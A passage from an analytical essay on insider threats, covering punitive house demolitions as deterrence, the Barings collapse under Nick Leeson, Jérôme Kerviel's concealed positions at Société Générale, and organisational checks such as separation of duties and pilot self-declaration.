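The district effect adjusts for lasting differences in violence between districts, and the year effect adjusts for changes in violence everywhere. Without these adjustments, districts with more demolitions seem to produce more attackers, probably because violent districts had more of both. With them, β is about −0.061, so each extra demolition multiplies the expected number of attackers in the next month by 0.941, a fall of about 6 per cent. A rise of one standard deviation, or roughly two houses, goes with 11.7 per cent fewer attackers.

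The effect faded over the following months. It also depended on whose houses the army destroyed. In 2004 and 2005 the army demolished almost 1,200 other houses because of where they stood, for instance near a border or a settlement, without accusing the residents of anything. A standard-deviation rise in these precautionary demolitions was associated with 48.7 per cent more suicide attackers. That estimate is less certain because it is statistically significant only in the district-level data and only after excluding the town of Rafah, where the army demolished an exceptional number of houses. *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022), a later study of Palestinian opinion, similarly found that punitive demolitions did not noticeably change people's political views, while indiscriminate ones made them more radical.

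Benmelech and colleagues worked hard to rule out other explanations. The result held when they excluded demolitions right after an attack, when the army was also likely to be doing other things in the area. But they could not control for preventive arrests, because they had no figures by district. They also could not tell whether would-be suicide attackers turned to other forms of violence.

It is also unclear whether love of family produced the effect. Demolitions in one district did not reduce attacks from neighbouring ones, although the army applied the policy everywhere and a man twenty miles away had just as much reason to fear for his parents' house. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that walking past a ruined house every day may humiliate people into inaction. Israeli officials tell of relatives who contacted the army to stop a planned attack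 and save their home. In those cases the threat influenced the family, and the attacker may have been just as willing to die as before.

Others doubt that punitive demolitions worked at all. The Institute for Policy Studies, a US think tank that opposes them, reports that the army stopped them in 2005 after internal studies found them ineffective. Klor (2021) described the evidence as mixed in *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, an interview given six years after the first study. The statistical result is probably good enough to reject the claim that nothing can influence suicide attackers, but it does not show that the influence is large or lasting.

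The moral objection is that the policy punishes people for what someone else did. Human rights organisations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that this made it a war crime. Israeli officials relied on an exception in the Fourth Geneva Convention, which allows an occupying state to destroy property when military operations make it absolutely necessary, and the court repeatedly declined to intervene. At the average rate of attacks, the army would have to demolish about 115 houses, with some 750 residents, to reduce the number of suicide attackers in the following month by one. It would take fewer demolitions in the most violent districts, where the army demolished more houses, but they would still affect many people who had done nothing.

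American writers faced the same problem after the attacks of September 2001. *Discouraging Terrorism*, an expert panel's report for the National Academies, concludes that it would be irresponsible to list what terrorists value, with matching threats to destroy it. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that the United States could deter terrorists if it were brutal enough, but that its humanity holds it back. If that is right, the restraint is worth keeping. A threat against relatives works because the attacker loves them and the state can reach them, whether or not they are guilty. The same reasoning would therefore justify doing much worse to them than destroying their homes.

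### A suicidal insider with no cause

Little of this would help with a pilot like the Germanwings co-pilot. He had no cause for anyone to threaten or accommodate, and no financiers or recruiters who might have been deterred. His employer had already trained him and given him an aircraft, so the early stages of preparation, when Trager and Zagorcheva think deterrence is easiest, barely existed. Their argument is about groups, and they say the rationality they find in terrorist groups need not extend to every member. If an insider crashed an aircraft for a political movement, their argument might well apply to the movement.

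Many people who think about suicide stay alive for the sake of those they love, which is a reason to keep a troubled pilot close to his family but not to threaten them. A threat would be cruel, and someone whose attention had narrowed in the way Shneidman describes might never think of it. By contrast, Benmelech and colleagues could locate the local commander who had sent the attacker in 114 of the 150 cases in the Israeli data, so other people had usually known of the plan and had some chance to change it.

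Trager and Zagorcheva discuss one form of deterrence that does carry over, which they call deterrence by denial. It means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that nobody thinks it worth trying. This reduces g and leaves v(S) unchanged, so it could work on a pilot who wants to die, as long as the cockpit's doors and crew rules would prevent him from crashing the aircraft.

The co-pilot probably feared losing his licence. That fear could not deter him from a crash he did not intend to survive, but it gave him a reason to hide his illness.

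## The view that the stakes themselves drove the harm

According to the third view of why stakes fail, some insiders are dangerous because they care so much about their job, reputation or freedom that, once they have put these at risk, they will take almost any gamble that might save them. Hiding a trading loss, unlike hiding an illness, gives the person a chance to fix the problem, because a trader can try to win the money back. Taking ever larger risks to win back a loss that would otherwise be ruinous is usually called *gambling for resurrection*.

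If a gamble cuts such a trader's chance of exposure from certainty to q, it saves him an expected (1 − q) × v(S), where v(S) is again the value he puts on his stake. This saving grows with v(S), so an employer who raises the stake strengthens both the reason to behave before a first offence and the reason to carry on after it.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Leeson joined Barings in London as a settlements clerk and moved to Singapore in April 1992. His main job there became trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Barings wanted him to exploit small differences between the Singapore and Osaka prices of futures on the Nikkei, Japan's main share index. This should have been almost riskless, because he was supposed to match every purchase on one exchange with a sale on the other.

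On 3 July 1992, two days after the Singapore office began trading, Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. It was nominally an error account, where traders could record and clear small mistakes. The National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings* says that its original purpose was to record the errors of inexperienced staff. Singapore's official inspectors argued that Leeson could never have meant it only for errors, because so many trades went through it in the first month. The difference matters here because, if he speculated from the start, he had no earlier loss to recover.

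The main British account of what followed is the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision. The Chancellor's summary in Hansard gives the hidden loss as more than £20 million by the end of 1993. A year later it was £208 million, according to Eisenhammer, Brown and Willcock in *Bank of England offloads blame for Barings collapse*. Leeson concealed it with false records and reports, while his apparent profits made him one of the bank's stars.

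Leeson had received a bonus of £130,000 for 1993 and was expecting £450,000 for 1994. His colleagues also had a lot to lose, because Barings paid out half its profits as bonuses. Davis (1995), in *Barings brought down by old-style approach*, calculated that recognising Leeson's losses would have cut the 1994 bonus pool from £102 million to about £10 million. Leeson later said from his cell in Frankfurt that he had been trying to protect those bonuses.

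In January 1995 Leeson was betting heavily that Japanese shares would rise and that the market would stay calm. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January. Leeson had hoped the Nikkei would stay above 19,000 points, but by 23 January it had fallen to 17,785, and he kept raising his bets. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that in early February he briefly recovered everything he had lost since New Year. But the losses from earlier years remained, and he kept betting. Most of the year's net loss came in the last two weeks of February, when all his markets moved against him.

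On 23 February a clerk on loan from London asked Leeson to explain a discrepancy. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office, and fled with her to Kuala Lumpur that night. Barings collapsed three days later with a cumulative loss of £827 million. The German authorities detained the couple at Frankfurt airport on 2 March and sent Leeson back to Singapore in November. He pleaded guilty to two charges of fraud and forgery, and the court sentenced him to six and a half years. He left prison in July 1999.

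The British investigators could not establish why Leeson did it. He refused to talk to them, and legal obstacles kept them from much of the evidence in Singapore. Eddie George, the Governor of the Bank of England, called it "a premeditated thing", which doesn't suggest panic. But The Herald also reports that George found no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally. This is a little odd, because Leeson had already collected a bonus on profits that were partly false.

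Nick Leeson's memoir is the fullest evidence about his state of mind, but after bringing down Barings he had good reason to present himself as frightened rather than greedy. In extracts printed in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* (1996), he says that losses of £60,000 terrified him at first, and that he grew numb as they rose into the millions. He also describes a boss ringing at two in the morning to demand another £2 million of profit to secure the team's bonuses. His trades are more reliable evidence because other people recorded them.

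### The doubling strategy

Brown and Steenbeek (2001), in *Doubling*, argue that Leeson kept doubling his position as prices fell. This is an old gambling strategy. A player who has lost some money bets the same amount again at even odds. If he wins, he breaks even. If he loses, his total loss doubles, so he bets that new total, and he repeats this until he wins.

Suppose a trader is hiding a loss of £23 million, about what Leeson says he was hiding at the end of 1993. He makes fair bets, each equal to his current loss, and stops as soon as he wins.

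| Bet | Amount at risk | Total loss if it fails | Chance of losing this and every earlier bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £23 million | £46 million | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | £46 million | £92 million | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | £92 million | £184 million | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | £184 million | £368 million | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | £368 million | £736 million | 1 in 32 |

After n failures the loss is 2ⁿ × £23 million, and the chance of reaching it is 1 in 2ⁿ. The two effects cancel, so the expected loss stays at £23 million however long the trader plans to go on. But if he must otherwise confess, continuing for up to five bets cuts his chance of exposure from certainty to 1 in 32. He has replaced a loss that a large bank could survive with a small chance of one that it could not, and nearly all the benefit goes to him.

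Trading costs usually make real bets slightly unfair. If each bet wins only 48 per cent of the time, the chance of losing five in a row rises to 3.8 per cent and the expected loss to about £28 million, but the trader still has a better than 96 per cent chance of escaping.

The strategy also looks like skill until it fails. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a doubler typically has a run of high, steady returns before the disaster, so his employer is likely to give him more money. The final loss, which they call inevitable, is certain only if he never stops. The trader in the example will probably recover his loss the first time. If he starts again with a new loss after each recovery, he is more likely than not to hit the run of five failures by his twenty-second attempt.

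Leeson's losses fit the arithmetic of repeated doubling well. They grew from £23 million to £827 million, which is just over five doublings, about three during 1994 and two in the first eight weeks of 1995. This alone is weak evidence, since any loss that grows quickly enough will double several times.

The daily records, which are better evidence, show that Leeson's net position grew with his cumulative losses from late January 1995 until he fled. He reduced it only modestly, and only when he was ahead of where he had stood on 26 January. The link between losses and position size was significant at the 1 per cent level.

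Brown and Steenbeek also looked for signs of Leeson's trading in total volume on the Singapore exchange. They measured each day's movement in Nikkei futures against that in Japanese government bond futures, because he was betting that shares would rise and bonds would fall. Between November 1994 and Barings' collapse, a movement of one percentage point against him was followed by about 4,400 extra Nikkei contracts the next day, on top of a base of about 26,000. Movements in his favour had no clear effect. This difference was absent in the previous four months and much weaker after he had gone. Bond futures showed no such pattern, so the case that he was doubling his bets after losses rests on the Nikkei futures.

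Leeson had another explanation, that his purchases were large enough to move the market. By the end he held 49 per cent of all outstanding Nikkei contracts for March 1995 in Singapore. Yet the Singapore price averaged less than one index point above the Osaka price, on an index of more than 17,000. The gap understates his influence, because other traders would buy in whichever market was cheaper and so spread the effect to both. Even if he was trying to hold up the price, he was doing it to rescue his position, and the attempt would have produced much the same pattern of ever larger purchases.

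### Capped personal loss

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the law professor and economist Steven Shavell studied people who can cause more harm than they can pay for, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. He explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything he has in either case.

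In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, L the harm, and y the assets of the person who might cause it. The socially best x minimises x + p(x) × L. If the person is risk-neutral and must pay for any harm he causes, he minimises x + p(x) × y. Because y is less than L, he takes too little care. He may also take up activities he should avoid.

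Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and cuts the chance of a £100 million accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. It prevents an expected £2 million of harm and is well worth having. But a firm with assets of £30 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only 2 per cent of £30 million, or £600,000, and the firm does without it.

Punishing carelessness instead of harm works better. If the firm owes nothing as long as it took the precaution, taking the precaution costs £1 million and skipping it costs an expected £1.2 million. The firm therefore takes the precaution, even though it could never pay for the accident. A bank can do the equivalent by dismissing any trader who exceeds his limit, whether he makes or loses money. The threat may stop a trader from crossing the limit, but it gives one who is already far beyond it no reason to own up.

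The capped-loss explanation predicts that traders will be reckless from the beginning, before they have anything to hide, because they keep a share of the winnings in bonuses and reputation while the bank bears nearly all the losses. It also predicts that traders with more of their own wealth at risk will be more careful, at least until they first need to conceal something.

### Absent marginal deterrence

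In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler considered how penalties for small crimes affect the choice to commit larger ones. If the law executes people for both minor assault and murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. Similarly, a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested this idea on data on US prisoners and found that steeper penalties were associated with less severe crimes. The prisoners were ordinary offenders, so the result is only suggestive about bankers.

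A trader who is already hiding £23 million risks little more by hiding £46 million. Unlike the explanation based on a capped loss, this one predicts that he may be as careful as anyone until he first does something serious enough to ruin him, and that his behaviour will then change sharply.

The bank can't easily fix this by punishing the largest losses more harshly. A trader who values his whole stake at £2 million and plans up to five doublings loses £2 million if he confesses now. If he gambles, he has a 1/32 chance of being discovered and, at present, losing the same £2 million, so his expected cost is only £62,500. Gambling would become the worse choice only if the penalty for being found with a £736 million loss exceeded £64 million. He does not have £64 million to lose, so the cap that Shavell describes also prevents the bank from restoring marginal deterrence by raising the maximum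 penalty. The bank could instead make the penalty for early confession much lighter, although a trader who knows this may worry less about the first offence.

### Risk-seeking after losses

Both of these explanations assume that the trader calculates coolly, but prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, does not. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, but each additional pound of loss hurts less than the one before. A person who is already behind may therefore prefer a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss.

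By Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) estimates for a typical person, a loss twice as big feels about 1.84 times as bad, and an even chance of it is weighted as if it were roughly 45 per cent. For the trader with a £23 million loss, an even chance of losing £46 million therefore feels only about 84 per cent as bad as accepting the loss he has, so he takes the bet. If he loses, he faces the same choice at twice the size and bets again.

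The same person would refuse the whole plan if he saw it laid out in advance. Prospect theory also says that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which helps explain why they buy insurance. On the same estimates, a 1 in 32 chance counts as about 8 per cent, and a loss of £736 million feels about 21 times as bad as one of £23 million. The plan then feels about 1.75 times as bad as confessing. So the theory best explains a trader who takes each bet as it comes. It also assumes that he feels the bank's losses as his own, which is plausible for someone who watches the balance all day.

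Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported in 1990 that people in their experiments who had just lost money were especially attracted to gambles that offered a chance to break even. Each bet in a doubling strategy offers that chance, because it is large enough to recover all earlier losses if it wins. If the urge to break even drives a trader, he should seek more risk after losses, even when he has hidden nothing, and less once he has recovered them.

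The best field evidence for this comes from traders on Chicago's futures exchanges who buy and sell for their own or their firm's account. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005) found that traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon. They also accepted worse prices for the chance to recover, buying higher and selling lower than the prices that had prevailed earlier. Peter Locke and Steven Mann found greater risk-taking after losses at the city's other large futures exchange. An ordinary bad morning is not a crime and seldom threatens anyone's career, so neither capped losses nor a lack of marginal deterrence explains this very well. Something like the urge to break even probably does. But an afternoon of extra risk is far less serious than losing £827 million, and these traders had nothing to hide when they started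 again the next day.

### What Leeson did when he was level

According to Leeson, he broke even once, in July 1993, when the market rose sharply and turned a hidden loss of £6 million into a profit. He could have closed the account, and probably nobody at Barings would ever have known. He was so happy that he thought he would never go through such tension again. On Monday morning he started using the account again, and he wrote that "it became an addiction."

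A capped loss explains what he did better than fear of exposure or a wish to get back to zero, because a trader with only those motives would have stopped that weekend. The secret account was still useful to him. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he used it during 1993 mainly to create profits in Barings's ordinary trading accounts, and those profits gave him his reputation as a star. Addiction, his own word, may also be part of the explanation.

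The view that the stakes drove the harm explains how Leeson's losses grew much better than how they began. In 1992 and 1993, ambition and the ease of hiding losses seem to have mattered at least as much as fear. He always won the money back until October 1993 but never after that, and by the end of 1994 he could not plausibly have explained the loss to anyone. His flight is good evidence that he still cared whether he went to prison. The view fits Jérôme Kerviel even less well, because when he concealed large profits at Société Générale he had no losses to win back.

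### Why most hidden losses do not ruin a firm

Fear of ruin can't fully explain a collapse like the one Leeson caused, because that fear seems to be much more common than such collapses. Mistakes are common on trading floors, and some traders must be tempted to hide them, but very few bring down their employer. Some confess, and others win the money back or get caught while the loss is still small.

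One requirement is time, and the chance of getting caught grows with it. Stigler observed that if an offender has a chance p of being caught each time, his chance of being caught at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Leeson had to keep his secret for about 660 trading days. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day, the odds against lasting that long would have been more than 700 to 1. For a fifty-fifty chance, he needed a daily risk of about one in a thousand. Few employees can expect a risk that low, but Leeson ran the office that kept the records of his own trades.

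He also needed more money than any trader could raise himself. The fifth bet in the example puts £368 million at risk, which is more than the capital of Barings. Head office supplied the money, and shortly before the collapse its funding of the Singapore operation had reached twice the group's capital. The economists Edward Kane and Kimberly DeTrask suggested that managers may have known about Leeson's position and let him go on because they saw no other way to avert disaster. If so, the managers were gambling for resurrection too, but Brown and Steenbeek report this only as a possibility.

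A limit on funding would have changed the outcome without changing the motive of the trader in the example. Suppose someone had refused to let him run up a loss of more than £100 million. He could then double only twice, his chance of exposure would be 1 in 4, and the bank would lose at most £92 million, which it would survive. With a £2 million stake, gambling would cost him an expected £500,000, so he would still prefer it to confessing.

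## The view that the organisation was the safeguard

The fourth view of these disasters is that only checks that work whatever the insider wants could have protected the passengers and the banks, and that in each case those checks were missing or people ignored them. A large organisation employs thousands of people over the years, and some of them will at some point be desperate, greedy, ill or careless about their own future. If any one of them can destroy the organisation, it has survived only because it was lucky in its staff. A cap on Leeson's funding, for example, would have saved Barings however he felt about his bonus or his liberty.

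The most basic check on a trader is *separation of duties*, which means that the person who performs a task does not also record or check it. Barings lacked it in Singapore, where Leeson ran the office that recorded his own trades. Société Générale had several departments whose job was to check its traders, and it still lost several times as much as Barings. Anyone who holds that checks are the real safeguard has to explain why all of those departments failed.

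### Bunn and Sagan on insider threats

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the American nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan (2014) make the general case for this view. They collected other industries' mistakes for people who run nuclear sites. Their main advice is that managers need measures against theft and sabotage even when they believe every employee is trustworthy. Background checks miss people who turn to crime only after years in the job. An honest employee may also steal if someone has kidnapped his family, in which case he is dangerous because of what he stands to lose.

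One of their examples is the murder of Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister sent troops against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After she received death threats, her security service posted extra guards at her home. The officer in charge later admitted that they were preparing for an attack from outside and had not imagined one from inside the house. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she did not see how she could call herself secular while removing people of one community from her home. In October two of her Sikh guards, a long-standing favourite and a recent recruit, killed her.

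Bunn and Sagan think leaders should not overrule security advice for political reasons. But Gandhi's reason was decent, and the officials' plan would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. Bunn and Sagan's other point, that more guards do not automatically mean more security, seems stronger, because each new guard was another armed person Gandhi had to trust.

The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas shows how an organisation can ignore an obvious warning. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people there, had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists, and his superiors at his previous post knew that he would soon move elsewhere. Some of them also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements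 would look like discrimination. Investigators had intercepted his e-mails to a suspected terrorist, but two of their offices each believed that the other was monitoring him, and nobody interviewed him or spoke to his colleagues.

Such warnings seem to be common. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. This finding is of limited use because plenty of harmless employees worry their colleagues too. If one employee in ten does so at some point and one in ten thousand is a saboteur, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every real one. Bunn and Sagan also chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot say how many organisations make the same mistakes without harm. Their examples are good evidence that checks often fail, but weaker evidence that better checks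 would have prevented these disasters.

### Kerviel's hidden positions

Société Générale's General Inspection department investigated Jérôme Kerviel from 24 January 2008 until May. Its report, *Mission Green* (2008), is the fullest account of what he did, but the inspectors worked for the bank, which was a party to the dispute.

Kerviel's desk sold products that let clients bet on shares and share indices, and bought matching investments so that the bank had very little at risk. The desk was allowed to have at most €125 million exposed to market movements. Kerviel secretly placed far larger bets and hid them behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He then withdrew the fictitious trades before anyone had to confirm or settle them. The inspectors found more than a thousand false entries and seven forged e-mails.

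| Period | Largest hidden position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About €15 million, in shares | Profit of about €180,000 |
| 2006 | About €140 million, mainly in shares | Profit of about €1.8 million |
| January to August 2007 | Just over €30 billion, betting that share indices would fall | Included in the next row |
| September to December 2007 | €30 billion, again betting on a fall | Profit of about €1.5 billion for the whole year |
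| 2 to 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise | Loss of €6.4 billion |

The profits for 2005 and 2006 are estimates from the inspectors' interim findings, published in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The usual loss figure of €4.9 billion is the €6.4 billion minus the 2007 profit.

The last position was almost 400 times the desk's limit. A fall of about 3 per cent in share prices would have wiped out everything he had made in 2007. After discovering the position, the bank sold it over three days and lost about 13 per cent of the position's value.

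### A profit he could not declare

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but they thought he stood to gain through his bonus. His official results rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, when he was the desk's biggest earner by far. He attributed €25 million of the 2007 figure to a new and legitimate strategy, which the inspectors estimated had earned only about €3 million. The rest came from unauthorised trades. His bonus for 2006 had been €60,000, and for 2007 he asked for ten times as much.

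The bonus gives him a motive for adding €22 million to his results. It poorly explains the €30 billion positions, because he could not declare most of what they earned. He used about €39 million of the hidden profit, mainly to cover €36 million of losses on unauthorised share trades. The other €1.4 billion or more did not increase his pay.

Loss-chasing explains much of Leeson's trading, but it does not explain these positions well either. The inspectors reconstructed the results of Kerviel's most-used portfolio for the three months when his bets first became enormous.

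| Month in 2007 | Result without the fictitious trades | Result in the bank's systems |
|---|---|---|
| January | Loss of €15.7 million | Profit of €0.6 million |
| February | Profit of €45.0 million | Profit of €1.0 million |
| March | Loss of €27.8 million | Profit of €1.4 million |

According to the inspectors' final figures, his hidden bet against the German share index grew from about €850 million in late January to €2.6 billion at the end of February and €5.6 billion at the end of March. He lost money in March, but he had made money in February, when a trader who only wanted to win back a loss would have had no reason to raise his bets.

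He did hide losses at times, and the interim findings suggest that he was hiding large ones in May and June 2007. But all the false trades they list as concealing his results in 2005 and 2006 hid profits, and from late July 2007 he was hiding profits again. He ended 2007 €1.5 billion ahead with no open bets on share indices. On 2 January 2008 he began to build his largest position.

In Thaler and Johnson's experiments on gambling after losses, people who had just won money were also more willing to gamble with it. This fits his trading in January 2008 better than loss-chasing does, though it is only a guess about one man. Fear of exposure may still have mattered, because no honest trader on that desk could have made €1.5 billion, and declaring the profit would have ended his career almost as surely as declaring a loss. His stake therefore gave him a reason to keep hiding the profit, but it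 does not explain why he went on to bet €49 billion.

### Eleven weeks without a manager

The strongest evidence for the organisational view is the timing. Kerviel's line manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. Until then nobody supervised the desk's daily trading, and in March Kerviel himself approved the results of his main portfolio. Before the manager resigned, Kerviel's hidden positions had never exceeded about €140 million. Within a fortnight they were six times that size, and by the time a new manager arrived they were about forty times that size.

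A change in supervision can explain the jump in Kerviel's bets, but a change in what he had to lose cannot, because his job, reputation and liberty were at stake in December as well as in February. He might have raised his bets anyway, since they had been growing since 2005, but hardly so fast.

The old manager had not been strict. From 2004 he let Kerviel bet on the market within a single day, although this was not part of Kerviel's job. In July 2005 he found that Kerviel had kept a bet of about €10 million open overnight and reprimanded him informally, but did not discover the fictitious trades that hid it. Even so, Kerviel's hidden bets stayed fairly small under this manager.

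The new manager had no experience of running a trading desk, and his superior, who knew this, gave him little help. He checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, as he was supposed to, but the fictitious trades made that position look small. He did not use two other tools that listed the day's trades and explained where profits came from, and the inspectors think either would have led him to the fraud. He told the inspectors he trusted his traders to answer questions.

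Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays, when a stand-in would have had to look after his trades. The manager two levels above him raised this formally four times in 2006 and 2007. Each time the manager accepted Kerviel's explanation, which was often about the death of his father, and only a hard manager would have pressed him further. If a rule had required everyone to take holidays, the manager would not have had to decide whether to insist.

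All this happened while the business was growing very fast. The number of trades doubled in a year and the front office grew from 4 people to 23 in two years, while the department that processed and checked their trades was short of staff throughout 2007.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted an alert whenever a control department wrote an e-mail about an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Their February 2008 report lists 75 alerts, and their May report lists 74 because they removed two and added one. In the May report, they linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and established no link for the other 10. The first directly linked alert dates from June 2006, nineteen months before the bank discovered what Kerviel was doing.

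In most cases someone asked for an explanation of the alert, got one and closed the matter, so it is not quite right to say, as people often do, that these alerts were ignored. In June 2007, for example, accounting staff found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and those of a subsidiary. They asked the operations department, as their procedures required, and it blamed a mistake about who was on the other side of the trades. Nobody told a superior, because the procedures did not require it. The inspectors found very few cases in which anyone had broken the rules.

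Managers did ignore some warnings outright. In April and May 2007 the operations staff told two of Kerviel's superiors that his explanations made no sense, and neither reacted. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex sent the bank questions about his trading, one of which mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. His manager saw the correspondence but did not follow it up.

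Seventy-four alerts in nineteen months is about one a week, which would have alarmed anyone who saw them all, but nobody did. They were spread over about a dozen kinds of check in several departments, and Kerviel varied his false trades so that he seldom had to deal with the same person twice. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with the way the computers recorded trades. That was a reasonable guess for any one alert. As at Fort Hood, the organisation had enough information to act but had given nobody the job of putting it together.

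### Whether Kerviel's superiors knew

Kerviel says that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it, which is a more serious accusation than carelessness. If he is right, the bank had working checks that his managers chose not to use.

The inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew about the fictitious trades or the size of his positions. They searched e-mails and recordings of telephone calls, but not all of them, and they could not question his first manager, who had left the bank. However, they suspected that an assistant in the operations department, who entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, had knowingly helped him. They could not question the assistant either, because of the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts.

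The bank supports part of Kerviel's account in its own report, where it admits that his managers tolerated unauthorised bets within the day and that this created a climate in which he "operated more freely". The seven forged e-mails are weaker evidence against him than they seem, since he sent most of them to control staff rather than his managers. A better argument against him is that the €1.5 billion never appeared in the bank's results. A manager who tolerated the trading because it made money would presumably have wanted the desk to get credit for it. His superiors probably knew that he broke the rules in small ways and did not ask where his remarkable results came from, but it is hard to believe that they knew about positions of €30 billion.

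A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, according to The World's *Jerome Kerviel sentenced in appeal to pay 1 million euros* (2016), a translation of a Le Monde article. He also had to repay the entire €4.9 billion. In 2012 the Paris appeal court reached the same verdict, convicting him of breach of trust, forgery and making fraudulent entries in the bank's computer system. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest appeal court, upheld the conviction but overturned the damages, according to Mediapart's *SocGen ex-trader Kerviel faces prison after losing appeal*.

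The Paris appeal court found that Société Générale's own faults had helped the fraud to grow, but left them out when it calculated what Jérôme Kerviel owed (Le Club des juristes, 2016). The French legal journal LPA (2016) notes that the Cour de cassation departed from its traditional case law by allowing a victim's fault to count. Kerviel's lawyer said that the new hearing would be the "trial of Société Générale", according to News Sniffer's *Ultimate rogue trader Jérôme Kerviel will go to jail for three years*.

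In September 2016 the appeal court in Versailles cut the damages to €1 million, about 0.02 per cent of the loss, and called Kerviel "partially responsible". Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016) reports that the judges put most of the blame on the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks and thought that Kerviel, however cunning, could not have lost so much if the checks had been better. But they could not reopen the question of his guilt. Société Générale (2016) welcomed the ruling, saying that it confirmed the size of the loss and restated that he had acted without the bank's knowledge.

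Kerviel made the argument again in a dispute over his dismissal, saying that an employee cannot be guilty of serious misconduct if his employer provoked or permitted it. The Paris appeal court ruled in 2018 that grave failures of control had made the fraud possible but did not make his misconduct less serious. The Cour de cassation (2021) rejected his appeal.

These rulings are consistent. The courts held Kerviel fully responsible for the crime and the bank largely responsible for how much it cost. A moderate supporter of the organisational view would say much the same. The rulings give Kerviel's stronger claim little support, because a bank can have terrible controls without its managers knowing what a trader is doing.

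The 2016 ruling also raised the question of what the bank had to lose. The journalist Martine Orange, in *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility*, points out that the bank had received a €2.2 billion tax break because of the loss. On the day of the ruling, two ministers asked the tax authority to examine the bank's tax position. If a bank can pass nearly half of such a loss on to taxpayers, it has less reason to pay for better checks.

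### Checks that depend on trust

The main reply to the organisational view is that it only moves the problem, because the people who carry out the checks have to decide whom to believe. Société Générale's control staff were formally independent of Kerviel, but when they found something odd they usually asked him about it. The first person supposed to check his trades was the assistant whom the inspectors suspected of helping him. Bunn and Sagan mention a database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which guards committed 41 per cent of the thefts. They recommend especially close monitoring of the people who know most about an organisation's security, but other people have to do that monitoring.

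The people who check on insiders also have something to lose, and this often gives them reason to stay silent. An officer who reported Hasan would have taken on months of work and risked being accused of prejudice. A clerk who challenged one of Société Générale's most profitable traders over what looked like a computer error could expect embarrassment if he was wrong and probably little reward if he was right. An organisation that relies on checkers is therefore still relying on personal stakes, but those of the checkers instead of the insiders.

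This reply shows that every check requires some trust, but some require much less than others. On 7 January 2008 the risk department noticed that Kerviel appeared to have an enormous exposure to a small broker. The cause was eight fictitious trades that he was using to hide his profit from 2007. A member of the support staff asked him to explain, and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades, and three days after the first alert the risk department considered the matter closed.

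But the accounting department had received a copy of the data before he cancelled them, and on 15 January its calculations showed the same exposure. Kerviel gave several more explanations over the next three days and then named a different bank as the real counterparty. On Saturday 19 January one of his superiors called that bank and learned that the trades did not exist. According to the interim findings, the superior called someone he knew personally. Even this check relied on trust, but the man he trusted had no reason to protect Kerviel.

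## Do harsher personal consequences make insiders safer, or make them hide?

Airlines can't examine pilots every day, so they rely on *self-declaration*, which requires pilots to report if they become medically unfit between examinations. Under European rules, a pilot who falls ill or starts taking medicine that might affect his flying must ask an aviation doctor whether he may continue. If he reports depression, he may lose his licence, at least for a time.

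The competing views of stakes lead to opposite predictions about this rule. If having a lot to lose restrains people, a pilot with a lot to lose should be quicker to ground himself, because he would lose more from a crash or a discovered lie, and harsher consequences should make flying safer. If having a lot to lose makes people hide problems, the same pilot should be slower to report his illness, and harsher consequences should put more ill pilots in the cockpit.

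### What the Germanwings co-pilot was protecting

The BEA concluded that self-declaration had failed in the case of the Germanwings co-pilot, who knew he was unfit to fly. It suggested three reasons for his silence: his judgement was impaired, he faced a large financial loss, and losing his licence would have ended a career he had probably chosen partly out of a love of flying.

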